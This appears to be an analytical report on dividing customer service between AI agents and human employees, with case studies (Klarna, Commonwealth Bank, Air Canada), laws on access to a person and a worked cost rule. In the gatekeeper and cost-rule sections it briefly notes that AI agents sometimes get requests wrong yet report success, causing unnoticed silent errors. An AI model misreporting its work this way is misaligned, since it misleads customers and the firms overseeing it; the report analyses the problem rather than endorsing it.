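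When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error would cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason for longer, it made the cheaper choice 87 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent. Newer models may do better, and none of these decisions involved talking to a customer. Because the differences between models were large, a firm should test its own agent before relying on this trigger, and again after changing the model.

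### Policy limits and stalled work

Some decisions need a person even when the AI agent is sure of the answer, because the agent lacks the authority to make them. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, give the example of a goodwill payment:

1. An agent reviews a refund case and proposes a credit that is above its limit.
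2. A reviewer changes the amount and records the reason.
3. The new amount is above a second limit, so another reviewer must also approve it.
4. Once they agree, an agent issues the credit.

The customer might never speak to either reviewer, so this process can provide authorization without a handover. It would not help someone who also wanted an apology from a person. A fixed limit can also stop an expensive mistake that a confidence threshold would let through because the agent's confidence was high.

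*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second program that watches for signs that an agent is stuck, such as repeating the same action three times or taking unusually long. Xu reports that 83.6 per cent of tasks succeeded with this monitor and 75.8 per cent without it. But the monitor handed over only three tasks in 517 runs, and only one of those succeeded, so handovers can't explain the 44 additional successes. The average run also lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too short for a language model to write a reply. The triggers seem sensible, but this test is not good evidence that they work.

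### What the employee needs to know

An employee who takes over has to learn what the customer wants and what the agent has already done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things that a handover should include. For the refund at Alibaba, the note might look like this:

- **Original request:** the customer's own words, saying that they paid 653 and got back 598.
- **Progress:** the agent checked the refund and told the customer that it had gone through.
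- **Reason for escalation:** the customer still says that money is missing.
- **Current state:** the order and refund records, with any changes the agent has made.
- **Suggested next step:** compare the refund with every charge on the order. The note should label this as a suggestion.

It is important for the employee taking over to see the customer's own words, because a summary could repeat the agent's mistake. If the summary wrongly said that a refund had gone through, the employee might tell the customer the same thing. When the agent can make changes itself, a list of completed changes is just as important, since an employee who didn't know about an earlier refund might issue a second one.

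Xu would also pass on the full conversation so customers never have to repeat themselves. But Alibaba's workers handled about three chats at once, which left them little time to read a long transcript. A short note with the transcript attached would probably suit them better. None of these proposals includes a test of whether a better note improves the service.

### Making it easy to reach a person

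The way a firm offers human help can also affect whether customers use its chatbot again. *Examining Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence Tools Chatbot and Voice Assistants*, a doctoral thesis, reports two experiments on customer service chatbots. People preferred a chatbot to another channel, such as a phone call, when their request was neither complex nor urgent. When the chatbot couldn't help, they were more willing to use one in future if the switch to a person involved fewer points at which they had to choose how or whether to continue.

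For example, a chatbot might ask whether the customer wants to talk to a person, then offer a choice of phone or email, then give a number to call. Connecting the customer in the same chat would remove most of those decisions. The thesis abstract does not give the size of either effect.

Customers with urgent requests might prefer an employee because the wait is more predictable. Someone about to miss a flight might choose a certain 12 minutes with an employee over a chatbot that could take 3 minutes or 15, even if the chatbot was faster on average. If customers cared only about average waiting time, urgency would not affect their choice, because it makes every minute matter more on both routes. A firm might therefore persuade more customers with urgent requests to try its chatbot by guaranteeing a quick handover to an employee than by making the chatbot slightly faster.

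### Telling customers that people are involved

Some firms avoid a visible handover by letting employees write replies through the chatbot. In *More Than a Bot?* (2023), Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues studied this arrangement at a telecommunications company in February 2019. The chatbot introduced itself as automated. When it was less than 95 per cent confident that it understood a message, it passed the message to an employee, who could approve or edit its suggested reply or write a new one. By DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula, a 95 per cent threshold makes sense if an error costs 20 times as much as an employee's help. Employees stepped in during 61 per cent of chats.

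The researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the service. One group learned at the start that a human colleague might answer, another learned it when an employee stepped in, a third received both messages, and the fourth received neither.

| What customers were told | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about employees | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
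| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

Telling customers that employees might read their messages increased the cost of human help by an estimated 38 to 70 per cent. Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the increase to how customers wrote. Customers who knew this used longer, more natural sentences, which were harder for the chatbot to process, so it passed more of their messages to employees. In a second experiment with 288 participants, people who learned about human involvement cared more about making a good impression, which partly explained the change in style.

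This explanation fits the message at the start better. When customers did not learn about employees until one stepped in, their messages were hardly any longer, but employee replies still rose by 38 per cent. Customers may have asked more follow-up questions once they knew they had reached a person. Chats in the experiment did tend to last about a minute longer when the company disclosed human involvement.

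Current language models handle full sentences well, so longer messages should no longer create so much work. Customers who know that people are available may still ask for them more often. They did so in this experiment when the company told them at the start, although 96.7 per cent of all chats contained no such request. Telling customers did not detectably change how well the service resolved problems. Most participants in the second experiment wanted to know about human involvement, and some said they would lose trust in a firm that hid it. Hiding it may therefore save staff time but risks a worse reaction if customers find out.

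### Does better automation reduce demand for people?

Customers may need time to adjust after a firm improves its automated service, so requests for employees may not fall right away. Wang, Huang and colleagues studied a telecommunications company that replaced its phone menus with AI that callers could speak to. The 2020 version of their study, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, found longer calls, fewer complaints and no detectable rise in demand for employees. But the version they published in 2023 reports a temporary rise in that demand, along with a lasting fall in complaints.

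For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced customers, while for complex requests they fell as customers learned from earlier calls with the AI. Some of the difficulty of complex requests may therefore come from not knowing how to use the system, which would affect infrequent callers more than frequent ones.

Speech recognition errors led to more complaints and more requests for a person, so some of the demand for employees came from the software's failures rather than the customer's original problem. The study compared AI with a phone menu, which is a low standard, so it does not show how callers would have rated the AI against an employee. The results suggest that a firm should keep tracking requests for a person beyond the first few weeks after a launch, because early requests may overstate the lasting demand.

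## What have companies changed, and when must they offer a person?

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia each reversed a decision about staff but kept using automated service. They are often cited as companies that replaced people with AI and regretted it. Most figures on their results come from the companies themselves.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an AI agent in early 2024 that could answer questions and manage refunds and returns. OpenAI's *Klarna*, published by the company that supplied the language model, lists these results for the first month:

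- It held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- It did the work of 700 full-time agents.
- Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents.
- Repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent.
- Customers resolved their requests in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

The software probably got the easier requests, which weakens the satisfaction claim. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has said customers often asked simple questions such as "did I pay Klarna?", according to the trade publication CX Dive. When researchers at Alibaba compared similar chats, they found that customers rated the AI agent lower than human agents.

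It is also unclear how Klarna arrived at 700 agents. Handling 2.3 million chats one at a time, at 11 minutes each, would take about 2,600 people working 160 hours a month. Klarna may have assumed that employees handle several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may include waiting.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring so that customers could always talk to a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He also said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, CX Today reports. Many reports, including Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*, described the change as a retreat from AI.

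Klarna's chatbot was still handling two thirds of enquiries, the same share as at launch, according to CX Dive. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski said the headlines were wrong and that AI was getting more of the work. The main change was that Klarna wanted to replace thousands of outsourced human agents with people it recruited itself, including its own customers, who could log in and work when they liked.

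Klarna also said in 2025 that response times had improved by 82 per cent and repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent. Both figures match the first month's results, which included a drop from 11 minutes to 2, or 82 per cent. They may therefore repeat the launch results rather than show how the chatbot performed a year later.

By November 2025, Klarna was claiming that the AI did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). In a later podcast interview, Siemiatkowski described human help as a "VIP experience" but also said that everyone who wants a person should get one. Those aims could conflict if human help became a privilege for the best customers. Klarna has continued to expand its use of AI, and in November 2026 it announced a separate personal assistant for shopping and returns (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

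### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports the staff's account that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

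Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) reversed its AI-driven cuts of 45 jobs in August and apologised. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The employees could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the contact centre received about 50,000 calls a day. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is less than 1 per cent of the weekly total, so even a small rise in demand would have cancelled it out. The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but not that the bot gave bad answers.

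The bank has since expanded its automation. By July 2026, a platform built with Microsoft was handling more than two million conversations a month by voice and message. A central AI agent works out what each customer wants and chooses a route:

- A chatbot answers simple questions, using current public information where necessary.
- Regulated matters, such as a fraud dispute, follow a fixed process.
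- A human specialist takes over when the customer's language suggests vulnerability, and receives the context of the conversation.

The bank is therefore sorting requests by stakes and emotion as well as by how much reasoning they require. It reports that about 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. Such a figure can include customers who gave up, unless the bank checks whether they got what they needed.

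iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes plans to extend the central agent to other parts of the business. The dispute over jobs also continues. In November 2026, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced a parliamentary inquiry over thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

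### Salesforce and smaller deployments

Salesforce, a business software company, sells AI agents and uses them for its own customer support. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. That September, Salesforce told CNBC that support cases had declined, that it no longer needed to fill vacant support engineer roles, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other work. The reduction therefore does not mean it dismissed 4,000 people. Salesforce has a commercial reason to present its agents as a success, and the staff numbers don't show whether customers got better answers.

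The Nordic bank Lunar claims that customers prefer its AI. *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of Lunar's customer sessions end without a person, and that 70 per cent of those get the highest satisfaction rating. The bank says this result is better than when people answered everything.

But the people also had to handle the hard sessions. Suppose they got top ratings in 75 per cent of the easier sessions and 40 per cent of the hardest fifth. Their average would be 68 per cent, below the AI's 70, even though they did better than the AI on the easier sessions.

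L'Oréal has instead given AI to its human advisers. Advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, but can now type a request, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The article reports a 64 per cent cut in the time spent on each case. Customers can still deal with a person, so this arrangement avoids some of the objections to automated service, but it saves less labour than software that works alone.

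### What customers tell surveys

The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said their interactions are easier when companies use generative AI, which writes its own replies. But 87 per cent said it is essential that companies using it offer a way to reach a human agent. Gartner's announcement only paraphrases the questions, whose exact wording could have affected these figures. Some of those who didn't report easier interactions may have noticed no difference, rather than finding them harder.

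Many customers who prefer self-service still want the option of a person. Gartner analyst Eric Keller told CX Dive that about half of customers have long preferred self-service and don't want to talk to anyone. If half prefer self-service and 87 per cent want a human option, at least 37 per cent must belong to both groups (50 + 87 − 100). Keller's figure is a rough estimate, but the overlap is clearly large. These customers may want a person available in case the software fails.

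Offering a person could also make customers more willing to try the software. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person. In September, Gartner (2026) reported that only 27 per cent of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Customers who cannot switch from a failing chat to a person may therefore avoid the chatbot in future.

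Openness to AI assistants also varies by channel. CX Dive reported that in an earlier Gartner survey of more than 4,800 consumers, 76 per cent of those who had mainly used social media for their last request were open to an AI assistant, compared with 35 per cent of those who had mainly used the phone. The channel itself may not cause this difference, because people may phone when their request is harder or because they already prefer talking to someone.

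BizTechReports' *64% of Customers Would Prefer That Companies Didn't Use AI* reports that 64 per cent of 5,728 customers told Gartner in December 2023 that they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their main concern was that it would become harder to reach a person. This result is often quoted as evidence that customers reject AI. The 2026 survey asked a different question, so we can't tell from the two surveys how much opinion has changed.

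### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a firm's liability for what its chatbot tells a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, as stated on another page of its website, and it refused his claim.

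British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A firm is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

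The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and its decision in this case didn't require Air Canada to offer a person. The tribunal's reasoning also doesn't depend on how complex the request is. Moffatt needed only one correct statement of policy, but the wrong answer cost him hundreds of dollars. A right to speak to a person would do little for customers in his position unless they had some reason to doubt the answer.

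### Laws on access to a person

Several laws require firms to offer a person, but they cover different firms and requests. The table also includes one bill and one planned proposal.

| Law or proposal | Status | When it provides access to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's customer service law (Law 10/2025) | In force since December 2025, with 12 months for firms to adapt | When a customer of a large firm or basic service provider asks for one |
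| EU directive on distance financial services (2023/2673) | Applies from June 2026 | When a firm uses online tools such as chatbots: before a contract, and afterwards in justified cases |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Applies since 2018 | When software alone makes certain decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Commission planned a proposal for late 2026 | Not settled; access to a person is one of the issues under discussion |
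| US Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization Act | Passed in 2024 | At any hour, for customers of larger airlines |
| California's food delivery law (AB 578) | In force since January 2026 | When an automated system can't resolve the customer's problem |
| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Bill introduced in the Senate in July 2025 | When a customer asks for a person based in the United States |

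Spain's law is the closest of these to a general right to reach a person. Firms can't use answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. On average, they must answer 95 per cent of requests for personal attention within three minutes. The law covers both simple and complex requests, but exempts most small firms outside basic services such as energy, transport and banking.

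The EU's existing rules are narrower. Someone buying insurance through a chatbot can ask for a person before signing, however simple the question is. The data protection rule depends on the effect of a decision. It could cover the automatic refusal of a loan, but not a question about a parcel. The Digital Fairness Act might create a broader right, but the European Parliament and national governments would have to approve any proposal before it became law.

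The American bill would also require firms to tell customers when the firm is using AI and where a human agent is located. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Some state laws deal only with disclosure. Maine's 2025 chatbot law, for example, requires a notice when customers might otherwise think they are dealing with a person, but it doesn't require the firm to make a person available.

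These laws base the duty to offer a person on sector or stakes, not on the complexity of the request. This avoids the problem of defining complexity, but sector and stakes are only rough guides to which customers need help.

### Should everyone have a right to a person?

The best argument for a general right to reach a person is that neither customers nor firms can reliably tell in advance which requests need one. A request can look routine until an item turns out to be out of stock, and software can miss signs that a customer is vulnerable. A general right lets customers decide whether they need a person once the software has failed them. It also stops a firm from using a narrow definition of "complex" to save money. This matters most with banks and energy suppliers, which customers can't easily leave in the middle of a dispute.

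The main argument against a right to reach an employee is cost. Suppose a firm receives 100,000 requests a month, and each one an employee handles costs £5. If the new right raised the share of requests that reach an employee from 20 to 30 per cent, the firm would spend another £50,000 a month, or 50p for every request it receives. It might pass this on to all its customers, including those who never want to talk to anyone. If it didn't hire enough staff, people with urgent problems would wait behind others whose requests the software could have handled.

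The extra demand for human agents might be small. In the telecommunications experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, few customers asked for a person, although telling customers about employees still raised costs. Keller argues that customers are more likely to return to AI when they can switch easily. If so, a well-run human option could increase the use of automation over time.

Access to a person also doesn't guarantee a solution. A firm could connect every caller within three minutes to an employee who can't approve a refund. Customers who need an exception would be better off with a right to have someone with authority review the decision. But that right alone wouldn't help a customer who can't explain the problem to the software.

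A duty to offer a person only when automation fails, as in California, costs companies less than a general right to one. But the company's own software may determine whether it has failed. If it doesn't detect its mistake, as happened in the banking tests, it won't offer a person, so customers need to be able to ask for one. That right seems worth the extra cost for essential services and decisions that are hard to undo, but the case is weaker for a small shop whose customers can easily buy elsewhere.

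## How can a firm decide which requests to automate?

Some laws require access to a person, but most firms can still choose whether software or an employee answers first. They can decide by comparing costs, as long as they include mistakes and customers' time as well as wages and computing.

### Four ways to combine software and people

| Arrangement | Who answers the customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
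| Automated only | Software, with no employee behind it | Customers whom the software can't help are stuck |
| Automated first | Software, which passes some requests to an employee | Some customers go through two stages, and some errors go unnoticed |
| Sorted at the start | Software or an employee, depending on the request | The firm may sort requests wrongly |
| Assisted employee | An employee who sees suggestions from AI | The firm still pays for a person's time on every request |

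Firms can combine these arrangements. Alibaba sorted chats into standard and non-standard ones and let an AI agent try the standard ones first, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

### Gatekeeper models

Operations researchers call the first stage of such a service a gatekeeper. Like a family doctor, it tries to solve the problem and refers the customer to a more expensive specialist if necessary. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, assume that the gatekeeper's chance of success falls as problems get more complex. They use the costs of each stage to calculate the best share of customers to refer. Referring too few wastes the gatekeeper's time on problems it probably can't solve, while referring too many gives specialists work that the gatekeeper could have done more cheaply.

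Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, apply this idea to chatbots. In one of their numerical examples, a firm has three employees, who transfer a problem to an expert if their first attempt to solve it fails, and earns a profit of 1.70 per period. Adding a chatbot raises profit to 2.40. If the employees then keep working on each problem instead of transferring it, profit rises to 2.70. Cutting the staff from three to two adds another 0.12. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the chatbot and from better service by the employees rather than from cutting staff.

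The best arrangement depended on wages and on the cost of training the chatbot. Of the 12 combinations that Dada and colleagues tried, using both a chatbot and employees at the first stage was best in eight, a chatbot alone in three, and employees alone in one. In their model, a chatbot that fails always transfers the customer, but real agents sometimes make a mistake and report success. A firm's calculation also needs to include these errors.

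### A cost rule

Six quantities are enough for a basic rule:

- *c* is the cost of the automated attempt.
- *e* is the chance that the request escalates to an employee.
- *q* is the chance of a silent error, meaning that the agent gets the request wrong and nobody notices at the time.
- *L* is the loss from a silent error.
- *H* is the cost of human service, including the customer's wait.
- *d* is the extra cost of a handover, such as the time the customer spends repeating the problem.

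Sending a request straight to an employee costs *H*. Starting with software always costs *c*. It also costs *d* + *H* if the request escalates and *L* if there is a silent error, so the expected total is *c* + *e*(*d* + *H*) + *qL*. Subtracting *eH* from both totals shows that automated-first service is cheaper when:

*c* + *e·d* + *q·L* < (1 − *e*)·*H*

The right side is the human work that the firm avoids. The left side is what it pays to avoid it.

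### Three requests in dollars

These figures are invented, but they show how the rule works:

| Request | *c* | *e* | *q* | *L* | *H* | *d* | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | $0.50 | 8% | 2% | $5 | $6 | $3 | $0.84 | $5.52 |
| Booking change | $0.50 | 20% | 5% | $100 | $8 | $4 | $6.30 | $6.40 |
| Booking change, with a check | $0.50 | 22.5% | 2.5% | $100 | $8 | $4 | $3.90 | $6.20 |
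| Complaint | $0.50 | 45% | 15% | $60 | $12 | $8 | $13.10 | $6.60 |

The firm should automate order status requests, which saves $4.68 per request. It could also remove the option to reach an employee, where the law allows. An escalation costs $9 here (*d* + *H*), so removing that option would save money only if leaving a customer without an answer cost less than $9.

The booking change is close to break-even, and silent errors account for $5 of the $6.30. The third row assumes a check that turns half of these errors into escalations, which raises the saving from 10 cents to $2.30. An unnecessary escalation costs $12, so the check would still pay for itself if it needlessly escalated up to about 18 per cent of all bookings.

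Complaints should go to a person, because trying software first costs $6.50 more. Without silent errors, the left side would be only $4.10, and automation would cost less even with 45 per cent of complaints escalating. At that escalation rate, automation saves money only if silent errors occur in less than about 4 per cent of complaints.

A near tie can also come from averaging two different kinds of request. Suppose 70 per cent of booking changes involve a single change and have a 2 per cent silent error rate, while the other 30 per cent involve several linked changes and have a 12 per cent rate. The average is still 5 per cent, but the left side is $3.30 for single changes and $13.30 for linked ones, compared with $6.40 on the right for both. Automating only the single changes would save an average of $2.17 per booking, almost as much as the check.

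That depends on recognising linked changes in time, which is difficult because many such requests look routine at first, as Chen and colleagues found.

### Lower satisfaction and human mistakes

The rule so far treats a correct answer from software as equal to a correct answer from a person. Customers may not, as the lower ratings at Alibaba suggest. A firm can add a term, *s*, for the cost of lower satisfaction:

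*c* + *e·d* + *q·L* + *s* < (1 − *e*)·*H*

Suppose a customer brings in $200 of profit a year, and starting with software makes customers half a percentage point more likely to leave for a year. Then *s* is $1. The left side of the booking case rises to $7.30, so the firm should use an employee. With the check, the left side rises to $4.90, so the firm should still automate.

*s* is hard to know because customers who give lower ratings don't necessarily buy less. For embarrassing requests, *s* could be negative. *s* should exclude customers lost through silent errors, since *L* already includes them.

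Leaving out employees' mistakes biases the comparison against software. If employees got 2 per cent of bookings wrong, at the same loss of $100, the average loss of $2 per booking would raise the cost of human service from $8 to $10. The right side would rise to $8.00, and the saving from automation without a check would grow from 10 cents to $1.70.

The same correction applies when an agent decides whether to escalate during a conversation. Escalating the booking costs $12 and an error costs $100, so by the formula from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the agent should act alone if it is more than 88 per cent sure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for mistakes by the person who takes over. If that person is right 98 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 86 per cent.

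### Sorting before anyone answers

A firm can send complaints straight to employees only if it can recognise them. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests: 600 about order status, 300 booking changes and 100 complaints. With the original figures and no check on bookings, starting every request with software costs $5,012. Sending the complaints straight to employees saves $650, reducing the cost to $4,362.

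Suppose the sorting misses 20 per cent of complaints and mistakes 10 per cent of order-status requests for complaints. The missed complaints cost $130 and the false alarms $281, which leaves a saving of $239. The false alarms cost more because order-status requests are six times as common as complaints. A firm with few complaints therefore needs very accurate sorting, or it may do better to start with software and make escalation quick.

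An employee could do the sorting instead. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from INSEAD business school, compares the two options. An employee who talks to the customer can pick up clues missing from the firm's data, but may also misdirect requests because of how the firm pays them. When such clues add little, the algorithm is better if |*a*| > √*v*, where *a* is the distortion from the employee's incentives and *v* is the variance of what only the employee can observe. For example, if incentives make an employee overrate complexity by 2 points, clues with a standard deviation of 1 point don't make up for it.

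In a hybrid system, an algorithm screens requests first and an employee sorts the rest. This helps when employees refer too few customers but not when they refer too many. A firm with the second problem would have to change employees' incentives or let the algorithm do all the sorting.

### What an assisted employee gains

The best-known evidence on AI assistance for human agents comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support to small businesses that used a large company's software. The company introduced an AI assistant at different times for different agents, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore it.

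Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. Managers chose who got it first, which could have biased the result, but a small randomised pilot produced similar gains. Customer satisfaction hardly changed, but requests for a manager fell by almost a quarter from a starting rate of about 6 per cent.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 per cent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in that rate and a slight fall in quality. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because they still worked faster during its outages than they had before using it, although there were few outages.

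The type of problem mattered as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped chats by how common their topics were:

| Topics | Share of chats | Reduction in chat time |
|---|---|---|
| Most common: payroll, tax and account access | 50% | About 10% |
| Moderately rare | 15% | 14% |
| Rarest | 10% | 11% |

AI assistance helps human agents most with moderately rare problems. The proposed explanation is that the AI has seen enough of these cases to help, but a typical agent has not. Agents already know how to handle common problems, and the AI has few examples of the rarest ones. A firm might therefore get more from automating its most common requests and using AI to assist agents with less familiar ones.

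Resolving 15 per cent more issues per hour means spending 13 per cent less time on each. If all of *H* were labour and the assistant cost nothing, the human cost of a complaint would fall from $12 to $10.43, and that of a booking change from $8 to $6.96. For bookings, that is less than the total cost of automated-first service without a check ($7.90), but more than the total cost with a check ($5.70).

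Firms shouldn't assume they will get the same 15 per cent. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba in which access to an assistant shortened chats by only 1.1 per cent. It raised ratings by 0.042 points out of 5 and made no detectable difference to how many customers came back about the same issue within three days. The Alibaba chats lasted about eight minutes, while the technical support chats lasted about 40. The assistant helped workers diagnose problems and communicate, but gave them no new authority to solve those problems.

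Ni and colleagues also found that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of workers and lowered them by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad or good results to be followed by more average ones. Ratings for the lowest-rated workers with the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, so the estimate attributes the whole rise to the assistant, including any improvement that would have happened anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data and found no strong sign of it.

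### Estimating the quantities

Most of the quantities in the rule can come from a firm's own records:

- For *c*, add up the cost of computing, software and the customer's time for each conversation. The cost of building the agent matters when deciding whether to have one, but not when adding a request type that needs no further development.
- For *e*, count transfers, plus customers who leave the chat and then phone about the same problem.
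- For *H*, multiply handling time by the employee's hourly cost, then add waiting. Ten minutes at $30 an hour and a six-minute wait valued at $10 an hour come to $6.
- For *d*, compare how long employees take on escalated requests and on similar requests that come to them directly. Add the customer's lost time.
- For *L*, add the cost of correcting the mistake, any money lost and the value of customers who leave.

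*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) priced errors in content moderation in a similar way, by estimating how much future business the company would lose. For customer service, *L* should also include what the customer loses. If a firm counts only its own losses, a wrongly cancelled ticket may look cheap because the passenger pays for it.

*H* varies during the day because waiting times do. If long queues raised *H* for a booking change from $8 to $12, the right side would be $9.60, and even the unchecked agent would clearly be cheaper. A firm could therefore send booking changes to employees at quiet times and to software at busy ones.

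Silent errors are the hardest to measure because nobody reports them at the time. The firm has to choose completed conversations at random and have someone compare each request with what the agent did. If the agent finishes 80 per cent of bookings alone and gets 6.25 per cent of those wrong, *q* is 5 per cent.

Repeat contacts are a poor substitute for these checks. At Alibaba, 43 per cent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, even though employees handled most of those chats. A firm can use repeat contacts to compare software with employees on the same type of request, but not to count errors.

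The sample also has to be large enough. If 400 checked bookings give a *q* of 5 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 7 per cent, which puts the left side between $4.30 and $8.30. Checking about 1,800 would narrow the range to 4 to 6 per cent. The narrower range still includes the break-even point, but a wrong decision would then cost only about a dollar per booking.

### Why the share kept from staff misleads

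Many firms report the share of chats that software finishes without an employee, often called the containment or deflection rate. This rate is 1 − *e* in the rule and leaves out *q*, so a firm can raise it by making its service worse.

Suppose a firm makes its agent escalate fewer booking changes, and the share that never reaches staff rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If half of the extra bookings end in silent errors, *q* doubles to 10 per cent and the total cost per booking rises from $7.90 to $11.70. The reported figure still improves, and it also counts customers who give up as successes. Each avoided escalation saves $12 and each silent error costs $100, so the change pays only if fewer than 12 per cent of the avoided escalations become silent errors.

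Similar targets cause problems with human gatekeepers. Shumsky and Pinker show that bonuses based only on referral rates don't always produce the best result, and that a firm may also need to reward the number of customers served. In experiments reported in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2023), people who faced a financial penalty for transferring customers cut transfers by more than the penalty justified.

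A bank's call centre inspired that research. Its employees' transfer rates for online banking calls ranged from 4 to 37 per cent, according to ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*. In 2018, the bank changed how it scored employees. Each call could earn up to 100 points, with 20 deducted if the employee transferred it, and each employee's score was their average for the month. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6 to 8.9 per cent within six months. The drop shows that the penalty changed behaviour, but not whether customers got better answers.

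A better target for the firm is the total cost per request, including the cost of silent errors. The firm can also track both ratings and repeat contacts, since the Alibaba assistant improved one without changing the other.

### Harder work for the remaining staff

Automation takes away the easy requests first. If the firm with 1,000 requests sends complaints straight to employees and everything else to software first, employees receive 48 order-status requests, 60 booking changes and 100 complaints. Complaints rise from 10 to 48 per cent of the requests they handle.

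The number of requests reaching employees falls by 79 per cent, but the cost of handling them falls by only 67 per cent, from $7,200 to $2,352. The average request that still reaches an employee costs $11.31, up from $7.20. If the firm also cut staff by 79 per cent, it would have about two thirds of the capacity it needed.

This also affects the other quantities in the rule. Longer queues raise *H*, and tired employees may make more mistakes. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models queues for human help, assumes human service is always perfect but suggests adding fatigue in future work. The spillover at Alibaba, where workers did slightly better on the chats they kept, shows a lighter load can help. That benefit could disappear if the firm cut staff until the remaining workers were as busy as before.

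New employees may also have fewer easy requests to learn from. An assistant could make up for some of this lost practice. But the gain could be smaller than 15 per cent if harder work leads the firm to keep mainly its most skilled employees, who benefit least from assistance.

### When to estimate again

A firm should repeat the calculation whenever it changes the model, its policies or its products, and when the mix of requests changes, such as during holidays. It should recheck close decisions most often. If *q* rose from 5 to 5.2 per cent, the decision for the booking change without a check would reverse, but no plausible change in *q* would reverse the decision for order status.

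It also helps to keep sending a few randomly chosen requests straight to employees, so that the firm can still measure what human service costs and how well it works. Doing so for 5 per cent of order-status requests would cost an average of about 23 cents per request. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) goes further, with a system that continually learns how well the chatbot and the employees perform and adjusts how much it relies on each.

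A better agent could reverse the decision on complaints. If it escalated 25 per cent of them and made silent errors in 3 per cent, the left side would fall to $4.30 and the right side would rise to $9.00. The firm should then keep sending complaints to people only if using software first would cost it more than $4.70 per complaint in lost goodwill.
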